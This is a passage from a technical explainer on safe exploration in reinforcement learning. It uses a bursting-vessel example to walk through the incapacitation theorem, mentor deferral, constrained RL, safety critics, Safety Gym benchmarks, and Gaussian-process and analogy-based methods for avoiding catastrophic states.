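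The title comes from applying this result to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Either the agent gets destroyed, or it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity to become unable to destroy itself. In world A, the vessel learner can't become incapacitated in this sense. Ten presses of "up" in a row burst the vessel from any temperature, so the burst stays accessible until it happens.

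The proof extends the two-worlds argument. Suppose the learner in world A never presses "up" at 90, even though it keeps returning there. Some computable environment matches world A in everything this learner observes, but gives the maximum reward forever once "up" is pressed at 90. The learner would never press "up" at 90 in that environment either, so its reward would stay below the optimum forever, which contradicts its guarantee.

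The same reasoning applies to a learner that tries something n times and then stops, because the reward might begin with attempt n + 1. The learner must therefore carry out every computable policy, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at one of these policies destroys the learner with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.01, this falls below 1 per cent after 500 attempts and keeps falling towards zero.

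A weaker guarantee, which only requires the gap to vanish on average over time, leads to nearly the same result. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question without trying.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It keeps beliefs about the environment and about how its mentor behaves. At each step, it may let the mentor choose the action, and the probability that it does so rises with the information it expects to gain. Otherwise, it takes the action it believes is best.

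Mentee, a learner that can defer to a mentor, provably does at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Deferring becomes rare because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and deferring forever at a fixed rate would require it to gain infinite information. But these results don't guarantee that Mentee is safe. It can still enter a destructive state when it isn't exploring, if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

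In tests of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, any agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of its steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it scored higher than its mentor and three agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. Part of Mentee's advantage over these three agents came from the mentor's knowledge of the traps, which they lacked.

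In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen summarizes his view as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it" and recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party. One commenter objects that the theorem concerns agents prepared for any computable universe, whereas people do very well without trying everything and know, for example, that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replies that people are only "pretty sure" the laws won't change, and that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

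The objection does limit the theorem, because a designer who can rule out strange universes doesn't need a guarantee that covers them. But the two-worlds argument applies even to two ordinary vessels with walls of different thickness. To avoid its conclusion, the designer has to know something about the particular vessel.

Another commenter asks for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful. Cohen can offer only the one for Mentee. The commenter considers comparing the agent with the best strategy in a limited class of simple ones, but finds that the obvious classes include strategies that pick the best answer by luck.

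### A prior that forbids every experiment

An agent that is given a prior and maximizes expected reward can have good reasons to stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe one that can always get a reward of 0.5 per step. A second action yields nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step afterwards, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it will never yield anything. At the start, trying it is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for the familiar action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever yield a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

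How much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment some weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy π, the dogmatic prior adds a great deal of weight to one environment. This environment behaves exactly as the agent's other beliefs predict as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

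The prior contains a number ε, which sets how poor the prospects under π must be before the agent considers leaving it. While the agent follows π, its beliefs have the weights

$$\text{disaster after any deviation: }\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad\text{everything else: }\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

These weights never change as long as the agent follows π, because both parts predict the same observations. Rewards can't exceed 1, so deviating from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If π has an expected value above ε, the agent keeps following it.

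Suppose π is "always hold" at 60 °C, which earns 0.6 a step on a scale where 10 points count as 1 and disaster counts as 0. With ε = 0.5, the agent gives disaster a weight of two-thirds and expects at most 0.33 from any other button, so it keeps holding and never learns that 70 °C is harmless. Its predictions about holding at 60 °C can still become perfectly accurate, because they cover only the action it takes.

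Leike and Hutter note an exception: in ergodic environments, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent does approach the optimum. Elsewhere, extra exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it, giving Thompson sampling as an example. A Thompson sampling agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again, acting on each pick for longer than the last. But Thompson sampling was one of the three agents that fell into the traps on the 10 × 10 grid, and the theorem about destruction applies to it. Leike and Hutter also warn that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous".

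A prior full of disasters doesn't necessarily make an agent safe either. The construction works for any computable policy, including "always up". With that version of the prior and a small enough ε, the agent bursts the vessel on its fourth press because it expects "hold" to be worse.

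## Why penalties and constraints come too late for the first accident

A designer cannot prevent the first burst by raising the penalty from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The learner chooses its actions from what it has observed, and it doesn't observe the penalty until a burst occurs. Two copies of the same program, one with each penalty, get the same readings and the same rewards of 7, 8 and 9 on the way up, so they burst their vessels at the same step.

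For the optimistic Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95, the entry for "up" at 90 develops as follows:

| Penalty for a burst | Entry before the first burst | Entry after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | −99,820 |

Holding at 90 forever is worth 180, so even the smallest of these penalties stops the learner from pressing "up" there a second time. A larger penalty makes a learner more careful if it knows the penalty's size beforehand and considers a burst possible, as in the calculation with worlds A and B, but both of these are priors.

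Ray and colleagues raise two further objections to fixed penalties. First, the designer can't work out the right size before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the learner acquires unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the learner may not learn the task at all. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy takes no account of safety during training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, to test a method that subtracts costs from the reward. The final policies stayed within the safety limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

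### A limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning takes harm out of the reward and counts it separately. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary model. The learner should find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}c_t\right]\le d$$

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost of a run. For the vessel, the −1,000 disappears from the reward, a burst costs 1, and the designer might set d to 0.01.

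Ray and colleagues want to make this the standard way of specifying safe exploration. They argue that it matches engineering practice, where safety means keeping a system away from hazards, and that reducing cost below some level no longer makes the system usefully safer. But they acknowledge that the model only defines which policies are acceptable. It doesn't provide a way to stay within the limit while exploring. The vessel learner doesn't know the cost function at the start, just as it didn't know the penalty. It receives a cost of 0 at every step up to 90 °C and first receives a cost of 1 when the vessel bursts.

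### The multiplier before and after the first burst

The most common way to solve a constrained problem is the Lagrangian method. It turns the constraint back into a penalty, but adjusts the weight of the penalty, the multiplier λ, as training goes on:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \left[J_r(\theta)-\lambda\left(J_c(\theta)-d\right)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable settings of the policy. The algorithm repeats three steps:

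1. It runs the current policy several times and measures the average reward and the average cost Ĵ_c.
2. It adjusts the policy towards a higher reward minus λ times the cost.
3. It updates the multiplier, with a step size η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\left(\hat J_c-d\right)\right)$$

Suppose the learner has a supply of vessels, makes ten runs between updates, and starts with λ = 0, d = 0.01 and η = 50. Its training might go like this:

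| Batch of ten runs | Bursts | Average cost | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 |

The multiplier λ stays at its starting value until the first burst. After batch 3, another burst counts as much as losing 4.5 points, and after batch 4 as much as losing 19. If the bursts continue, λ keeps rising until they become rare enough. If the learner has only one vessel, that vessel has already burst by the time λ first rises.

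Starting with a high multiplier doesn't help. A λ of 20 still multiplies a measured cost of zero, so it doesn't make "up" at 90 °C any less attractive. λ also falls by 0.5 after every batch without a burst (it would stay at 20 only if d = 0), so a learner that spends its first 40 batches at harmless temperatures reaches 90 °C with λ at zero.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

An expected cost is an average over many runs. Vignola and colleagues point out that their constraint, which limits expected cost, doesn't guarantee that each run stays within the limit. In practice, a learner can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs, and these can easily include no rare accidents. A policy that bursts one vessel in 50 does so at twice the rate that a limit of 0.01 allows, but has a two-in-three chance of completing 20 runs without a burst.

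The average also does not show how the harm is distributed across runs. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, a policy just meets the limit whether it takes 25 unsafe steps in every run or is unsafe at every step of one run in 40 and safe in the others.

A designer can choose a stricter constraint. Ray and colleagues list limits on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some amount, limits on the average cost of the worst runs, and limits that apply in each state separately:

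$$\text{for every state } s:\quad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[c(s,a)\right]\le d$$

With d = 0, this last constraint forbids "up" at 90 altogether. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses signals at each step and a survival requirement. Testing it on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark, meant dealing with tasks designed around cumulative cost budgets.

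But a stricter limit doesn't warn the learner any earlier. To obey the constraint at 90 °C, it has to know c(90, up), which it can find out only by pressing the button.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates, for each state and action, the probability of a later failure. It learns from recorded failures, and because it generalizes, it can help the learner avoid states that resemble those where earlier runs failed.

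Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built a critic that overestimates the danger on purpose. The only safety information their learner receives is a signal of 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Before each action, the learner proposes one from its current policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate Q_C passes a test:

$$Q_C(s,a)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\left(\chi-\hat V_C\right)$$

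χ is the permitted probability of failure per run, and V̂_C is the average number of failures per run in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and no recent failures, an action passes if its estimated risk is at most 0.0003. After a round with more failures than χ allows, the threshold is negative. If an action fails the test, the learner proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The algorithm also keeps each new policy close to the last one, so that the failure rate can't jump between updates.

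The overestimate comes from the way the critic learns. Training minimizes

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_C(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]$$

The first part, weighted by α, raises the estimate for actions that the current policy is likely to choose and lowers it for actions that are common in the data. An action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than the data alone would give. The second part fits the estimates to a target y, which combines the observed failure signal with the critic's estimate for the next state.

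Before the first burst, every failure signal in the vessel's record is 0, so an ordinary critic has no evidence of risk and allows "up" at 90 °C. A conservative critic may raise its risk estimate for that action, but the same reasoning applies to "up" at 60 °C when that is untried. An overestimate large enough to block "up" at 90 °C can also keep the learner from ever leaving 60 °C. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that with a very large overestimate, no action would pass the test and the algorithm would stop, so they cap the search at 100 proposals.

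Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that a learner with only a failure signal to learn from must fail a few times, so "0 failures is impossible". Other methods assume more than this signal, for example a default controller known to be safe, knowledge of all the unsafe states, or a function that the learner can query to check whether a state is safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the probability of failure stays bounded at every update. If χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, so the bound on failures at most about doubles when a training run is four times as long. Failures become rarer as training continues, but the bound does not rule out the first one.

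The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without letting it leave a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. One of the comparison methods was an ordinary learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure. The conservative critic cut the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Two of those methods, including one with a non-conservative safety critic, also got close to zero failures per run, but later. Bharadhwaj and colleagues observed quite a few failures early on even with χ set to zero, when the critic's estimates were still poor. The average fell below the chosen limit after about 500 runs.

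The learners also had some prior knowledge. For the walking task, every learner started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing. In another test, the researchers gave the learners 1,000 records of the car task, each marked safe or unsafe, and failures during training fell further.

### Counting accidents during training

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. In the benchmark's 18 constrained environments, a simulated robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The published tests set a limit of 25 steps with unsafe contact, on average, per 1,000-step run.

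The tests compared PPO and TRPO, two standard learning algorithms, with versions that use a Lagrangian multiplier, and with CPO, which recalculates the weight of the constraint at every update. All figures are relative to unconstrained PPO:

| Method | Task reward | Final policy's cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
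| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The multiplier brought the final policies close to the limit and cut the safety cost accumulated during training by about three-quarters, but it also lost much of the reward. The remaining quarter still includes many accidents. A run of 10 million steps that met the limit exactly throughout training would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. A robot in Safety Gym can enter a hazard area, receive a cost of 1 and keep driving, but a burst vessel can't keep working.

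According to Ray and colleagues, standard learners that keep no record of old experience and have no model of the environment have a basic limitation: they "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Once such a learner behaves safely, its new data contain no accidents to reinforce what it has learned.

According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies evaluate only the reward and cost of the final policy, which leaves out accidents during training. Such results can be very good, but they are evidence only about safety after training. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the finished policies had an average cost of at most 0.03 in each of 11 environments, over 1,500 test runs per environment.

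Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far each method's cost exceeded the limit on average during training. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds. In a task where a humanoid robot has to keep below a speed limit, all four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. For P3O, which raises its penalty after violations, the average excess was larger than the limit itself. P3O also learned fastest overall, so a comparison of rewards alone would have favoured it. In every task where either version of the multiplier method violated the limit, the version that damps swings in λ did so less than the plain one. In two navigation tasks, every method violated the limit noticeably, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the learner first having to discover which behaviours are unsafe.

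*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) describes a learner that starts with a specification of which states are unsafe, such as those where a robot's body is too low, but without a model of the dynamics. While exploring, it learns a barrier function, which bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and uses it to identify and replace actions that would be violations.

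| Task | Violations during training | Share of training by which 90% had occurred | Average cost per test run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82% | 18.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% | 0 |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% | 0 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27% | 0 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 53% | 0 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 0 |

Five of the seven final policies had zero cost in the tests, after between 24 and 105,113 violations in training. The counts may overstate the number of real accidents, because the algorithm identifies violations with its learned barrier and can flag an action that would have been harmless. Even so, this learner had a danger signal, equivalent to a red line on a thermometer, that the vessel learner lacks.

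Totals also depend on how researchers add up the costs. In the hardest test of *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), the learner accumulated a violation of about 1,207, while its best reward was 0.021 out of a possible 1. The formula behind this total lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. For 100 vessel runs with one burst and a limit of 0.01, it gives a violation of zero. Tomilin and colleagues use a measure that doesn't allow offsetting. If the learner makes those runs in batches of ten, their measure gives an average excess of 90 per cent of the limit.

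### Where the first failure is affordable

Penalties, multipliers and critics reduce repeated accidents, which is enough where the first accident is tolerable. A factory with 1,000 identical vessels could use one Q-table for all of them and heat one vessel ahead of the rest. After that vessel was lost, the lowered entry for "up" at 90 would protect the other 999. Lessons about harm may also carry over to new tasks. Ray and colleagues expect a learned cost function such as "do not physically strike a human" to remain useful when a robot's job changes, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little use for another.

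In a simulator, failures do almost no harm. Training there is also fast. In one run, Tomilin and colleagues completed 500 million steps in 13 minutes on a single graphics processor. At one press a minute, the same number of steps on a real vessel would take about 950 years. An engineer can then install the finished policy, "go up below 90, hold at 90", on a real vessel.

But the simulated vessel bursts at 100 °C only because a programmer made it do so. If the programmer wrongly believes the real vessel has the thicker walls of world B, the learner will find that holding at 100 °C earns the most. It will finish training without an accident, and the installed policy will burst the real vessel on its fourth press.

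## Assumptions about the environment that let a learner predict danger

A learner on the real vessel can predict danger with less prior knowledge than a simulator needs. Suppose an engineer attaches a strain gauge to the wall to measure how far the steel has stretched, on a scale where the vessel bursts above 100. The learner knows this limit, knows that "up" adds 10 degrees, and has a bound on how much the strain can rise per step. If it starts at a temperature that is certainly safe, it can work out that 100 °C may be dangerous without ever heating the vessel that far.

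The two-worlds argument makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable, and Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed.

### What a strain gauge adds

Let g(s) be the strain at temperature s, and let L be the most it can change between neighbouring temperatures (mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant). The safe set S contains the temperatures that the learner has grounds to believe are harmless. It may add a temperature s if

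$$\text{for some } s'\in S:\quad g(s')+L\,d(s,s')\le 100$$

where d counts the 10-degree steps between the two temperatures. The true strain at 100 °C is 101, which the learner doesn't know.

| Temperature | Gauge reading | Highest possible strain one step up, L = 20 | The same, L = 15 | True strain one step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 40 | 60 | 55 | 52 |
| 70 °C | 52 | 72 | 67 | 66 |
| 80 °C | 66 | 86 | 81 | 83 |
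| 90 °C | 83 | 103 | 98 | 101 |

With a bound of 20, the learner may go to 90 °C but must stop there, because 83 + 20 exceeds 100. It doesn't have to check each temperature on the way, because the first reading is 40 and three steps can add at most 60, which keeps the reading at 90 °C within the limit of 100.

The bound doesn't resolve the two-worlds argument. If a vessel with thicker walls also read 83 at 90 °C but only 95 at 100 °C, the learner would stop at 90 °C there too and give up a point at every step.

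With a bound of 15, the learner calculates 83 + 15 = 98, raises the temperature and bursts the vessel. The readings had already broken this bound, which at 80 °C allowed at most 81 for the next reading, when the gauge showed 83. A designer could tell the learner to stop whenever a reading breaks the bound, but that rule wouldn't help with a bound of 17. That bound fits all four readings, which rose by 12, 14 and 17, and it allows another step because 83 + 17 is exactly 100. The actual rise is 18, so the vessel still bursts. Readings from safe temperatures can't confirm that a bound holds at the next temperature, although they can refute it.

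### Noisy readings and Gaussian processes

Real gauges are noisy, so the learner needs an estimate of the strain and a measure of how far off it may be. A Gaussian process provides both. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, in this case over possible strain curves. The designer chooses a kernel k(s, s′), which sets how strongly the values at two temperatures go together. After t readings y, with noise of variance σ², the estimate and its variance at any temperature s are

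$$\mu_t(s)=\mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(s)=k(s,s)-\mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(s)$$

The vector **k** holds the kernel values between s and the measured temperatures, the matrix **K** holds those among the measured temperatures, and **I** is the identity matrix. (The formula for μ takes the average curve before any readings to be zero.)

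Uncertainty grows with distance from a reading. Suppose the strain at each temperature has a standard deviation of 30 before any reading, and a common bell-shaped kernel gives neighbouring temperatures a correlation of 0.9. One exact reading cuts the standard deviation to zero at that temperature, to about 13 one step away and to about 23 two steps away.

The learner then forms an interval μ ± √β·σ and bases its predictions on the unfavourable end. If the interval at 80 °C runs from 62 to 70, the learner adds the bound to 70. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, explores this way. It tries only settings in the safe set, updates the intervals, and adds any settings that the new intervals show to be safe. Engineers have used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors.

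The factor β decides how cautious the learner is. In Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the safety proof uses

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

where δ is the permitted probability of ever visiting an unsafe state and γₜ is the most that t readings can reveal about the curve. B limits the curve's norm, a number that is larger the more sharply the curve varies relative to the kernel. For δ = 0.01, t = 10 and γₜ = 1, the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations each way. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, or 1.4 standard deviations, to show that less cautious settings can work. They describe this choice as aiming at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

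Fiedler (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, notes that implementations of SafeOpt-like methods typically use rules of thumb that invalidate all safety guarantees. A newer formula for β restores the guarantees, but it still needs the norm bound B, which engineers rarely know. According to *PACSBO* (2024), setting this bound too high can make the learner overly conservative, while setting it too low may lead to unsafe exploration. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

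Fiedler's remedy, LoSBO, uses a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, like the vessel's L, instead of the norm. But according to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. That paper estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. It also cites the observation that a curve fitted to data has a lower norm than the true curve, which matches the vessel's bound of 17. PACSBO also estimates the norm, but it still assumes that the true curve belongs to the family of functions that the kernel defines.

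The vessel may also change. If repeated heating weakens the steel, yesterday's reading of 83 may be too low today. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) therefore models safety as a function of both time and place.

### Checking the way back

SafeOpt can try any setting it has judged safe, whereas a vessel learner has to pass through the temperatures in between. It also has to be able to leave each temperature safely. If the reaction became self-heating at 90 °C, every button there would lead to 100 °C. The gauge would still show a harmless 83 at 90 °C, but the learner would have no safe action left.

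SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, therefore puts three conditions on each new state:

$$\hat S_t=\left\{s\in S_t:\ s\in R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\ \text{ and }\ s\in \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})\right\}$$

Sₜ contains the states that are safe according to the intervals and the bound L. R^reach contains the states that the learner can reach in one step from the previous safe set, and R̄^ret contains those from which it can return to that set through states in Sₜ. The learner must know what each action does to compute R^reach and R̄^ret, so SafeMDP assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

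Among the permitted states, SafeMDP looks for "expanders", where a sufficiently favourable reading would show that at least one more state is safe. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander. With a bound of 20, 90 °C is an expander as long as its strain might be 80 or less, because the strain at 100 °C would then be at most 100, which is within the limit. Once the gauge shows 83 at 90 °C, no further reading can enlarge the safe set, and exploration ends.

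Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP visits no unsafe state and finds every safely reachable state, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many readings. They tested it on a terrain model of Mars, in a 120 by 70 metre area with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. Slopes above 30 degrees might damage the rover, and the learner kept to slopes of at most 25 degrees. The rover had to measure the heights as it went, whereas the one in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiment had a terrain model from the start.

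SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that ignored expanders was safe but covered only a small part of that area. A version without the return requirement soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. One without the slope limit crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, as did a random explorer. These results don't test the theorem directly, because the experiment used the smaller β and tuned kernel settings, and it used only the intervals, not the bound L, to decide which moves were safe.

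### Similar actions

A learner can also predict danger by assuming that an action has the same effect in different states. Suppose it knows that 100 °C is deadly but not what the buttons do. If it assumes that each button has the same effect at every temperature, it can press all three at 60 °C, see that "up" adds 10 degrees, and conclude that "up" at 90 °C would burst the vessel. It also learns that "down" will lower the temperature from 90 °C.

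Roderick and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration, or ASE. Their model is the high-wire artist Philippe Petit, who would want to practise on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The designer gives the learner a function α, which matches the outcomes of one action with those of another, and a distance Δ, which limits how much their probabilities differ:

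$$\sum_{s'}\left|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\right|\le\Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)$$

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. For the two ropes, α matches each position on the practice rope with the same position on the high rope, and Δ is 0 if the two ropes behave identically.

ASE also works where outcomes involve chance, which SafeMDP doesn't allow. This takes further assumptions:

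- The learner can move freely between all states in its initial safe set.
- It knows a number τ such that every outcome that can happen at all has a probability of at least τ. If τ is 0.1, an outcome that hasn't appeared in 44 tries has less than a 1 per cent chance of having been missed. Without such a number, the learner could never rule out a rare and deadly outcome.
- For each safe action just outside the known safe set, a way back exists whose every step resembles some action inside the set, with Δ at most τ/4.
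- The learner can travel between safe states in a reasonable number of steps.

The learner plans an optimistic route to its goal and follows it if the whole route lies in the safe set. Otherwise, it first tries actions inside the set that resemble the uncertain steps on the route. Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never takes a dangerous action and the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

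In the grid world and platform game, ASE reached no unsafe states, and neither did versions of R-MAX and epsilon-greedy that could choose only actions from the growing safe set. The ordinary versions used the same analogies but still reached hundreds or thousands of unsafe states, so it was the restriction to the safe set that kept the other versions safe. ASE took far fewer poor actions than the other safe learners before it settled on a good policy, because it tested only what mattered for its route.

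But the guarantee depends on the analogies being correct. If the vessel's heater is stronger at high temperatures, so that "up" adds 20 degrees at 80 °C, a learner that has tested "up" only at 60 °C will press it at 80 °C and burst the vessel.

### How good a prior has to be

A softer prior gives the learner a starting belief about the dynamics that experience can correct. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) compares three such beliefs. The learner crosses a slippery bridge in a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It can move in four directions or stay put. Each action works 96 per cent of the time and otherwise moves the learner in another random direction. The learner can see which cells within two steps are unsafe, as if the vessel learner could see the 100 °C limit from 80 °C upwards.

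The learner stores its belief as a count for each possible outcome of each action. The expected probability of an outcome is its share of the total count, and each observed move adds 1 to the count for its outcome. An uninformative prior starts every count at 1, which gives each of the five outcomes a probability of 20 per cent. A weak prior starts the intended outcome at 12 and the others at 1, which gives the intended outcome 75 per cent and the others 6.25 per cent each. An accurate prior starts them at 96 and 1, which matches the true probabilities of 96 per cent and 1 per cent each.

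From these beliefs, the learner estimates the risk of entering an unsafe cell within the next two steps, and adds a margin for its own uncertainty:

$$\Phi=\bar\varrho+\sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}$$

Here ϱ̄ is the expected risk, V̄ its variance and C the required confidence. For C = 0.9, the margin is three standard deviations. C falls as the learner returns to the same state, so the learner gradually accepts actions it is less sure about. It may take any action with Φ below a chosen limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

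Each row gives the average for ten learners:

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Entered an unsafe cell | Crossed the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 32.1 | 424.3 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

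At a risk limit of 1 per cent, the weak prior led to far fewer accidents than the accurate one. It overestimated the chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell, so the learner stayed one cell further from the edge. The learner with the accurate prior correctly estimated the risk next to the edge at about 1 per cent, which the limit allowed, so it moved there and occasionally slipped. A stricter limit of 0.33 per cent nearly eliminated its accidents too.

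But a pessimistic prior isn't a dependable substitute for an accurate one. When Mitta and colleagues added four diagonal moves, the weak prior with the 1 per cent limit led to 14.5 accidents and only 17.6 crossings, while the accurate prior led to 15.4 accidents and 391.7 crossings.

A stricter limit raised the accidents of the learner with the uninformative prior from 54 to about 139 per 500 episodes. Near any unsafe cell, it judged every action too risky and had no basis for choosing the least risky one, so it picked at random. If the action turned out well, the learner judged it the safest and kept repeating it. In one run, the learner settled on "stay" in a cell near the danger, where it would remain until it slipped.

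Some learners never tried actions that may have been optimal. Mitta and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants guarantees has to accept incomplete exploration.

### One policy for many possible vessels

A learner with a belief about the dynamics can also plan for several possible models of the environment at once. Suppose three models of the vessel fit all readings so far and predict strains of 96, 99 and 102 at 100 °C. A learner that plans with their average, 99, raises the temperature to 100 °C, while one that requires safety in every model stays at 90 °C.

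Vignola and colleagues build their 2026 algorithm, SBSRL, on this idea. Besides the approximate model, its error bound (here B) and the assumed safe policy, the proof needs noise that follows a normal distribution and a kernel smooth enough for the learner to reduce its uncertainty with a limited amount of data. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws M candidate models at random from a Gaussian process.
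2. It trims each candidate to the range that the data collected so far still allow.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the average model, subject to two conditions. The expected cost must stay below the limit d, minus a safety margin, in every candidate, and the policy must lead through situations about which the learner is still sufficiently uncertain.
4. It runs this policy for one episode, adds the data and returns to step 2. When no safe policy would teach it enough, it drops the requirement to explore and keeps the best safe policy.

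The proof doesn't need every candidate to be realistic. One of them has to lie close to the true dynamics, because a policy that is safe in all candidates is then safe in that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference. If a random candidate is close enough with probability p, the learner needs

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

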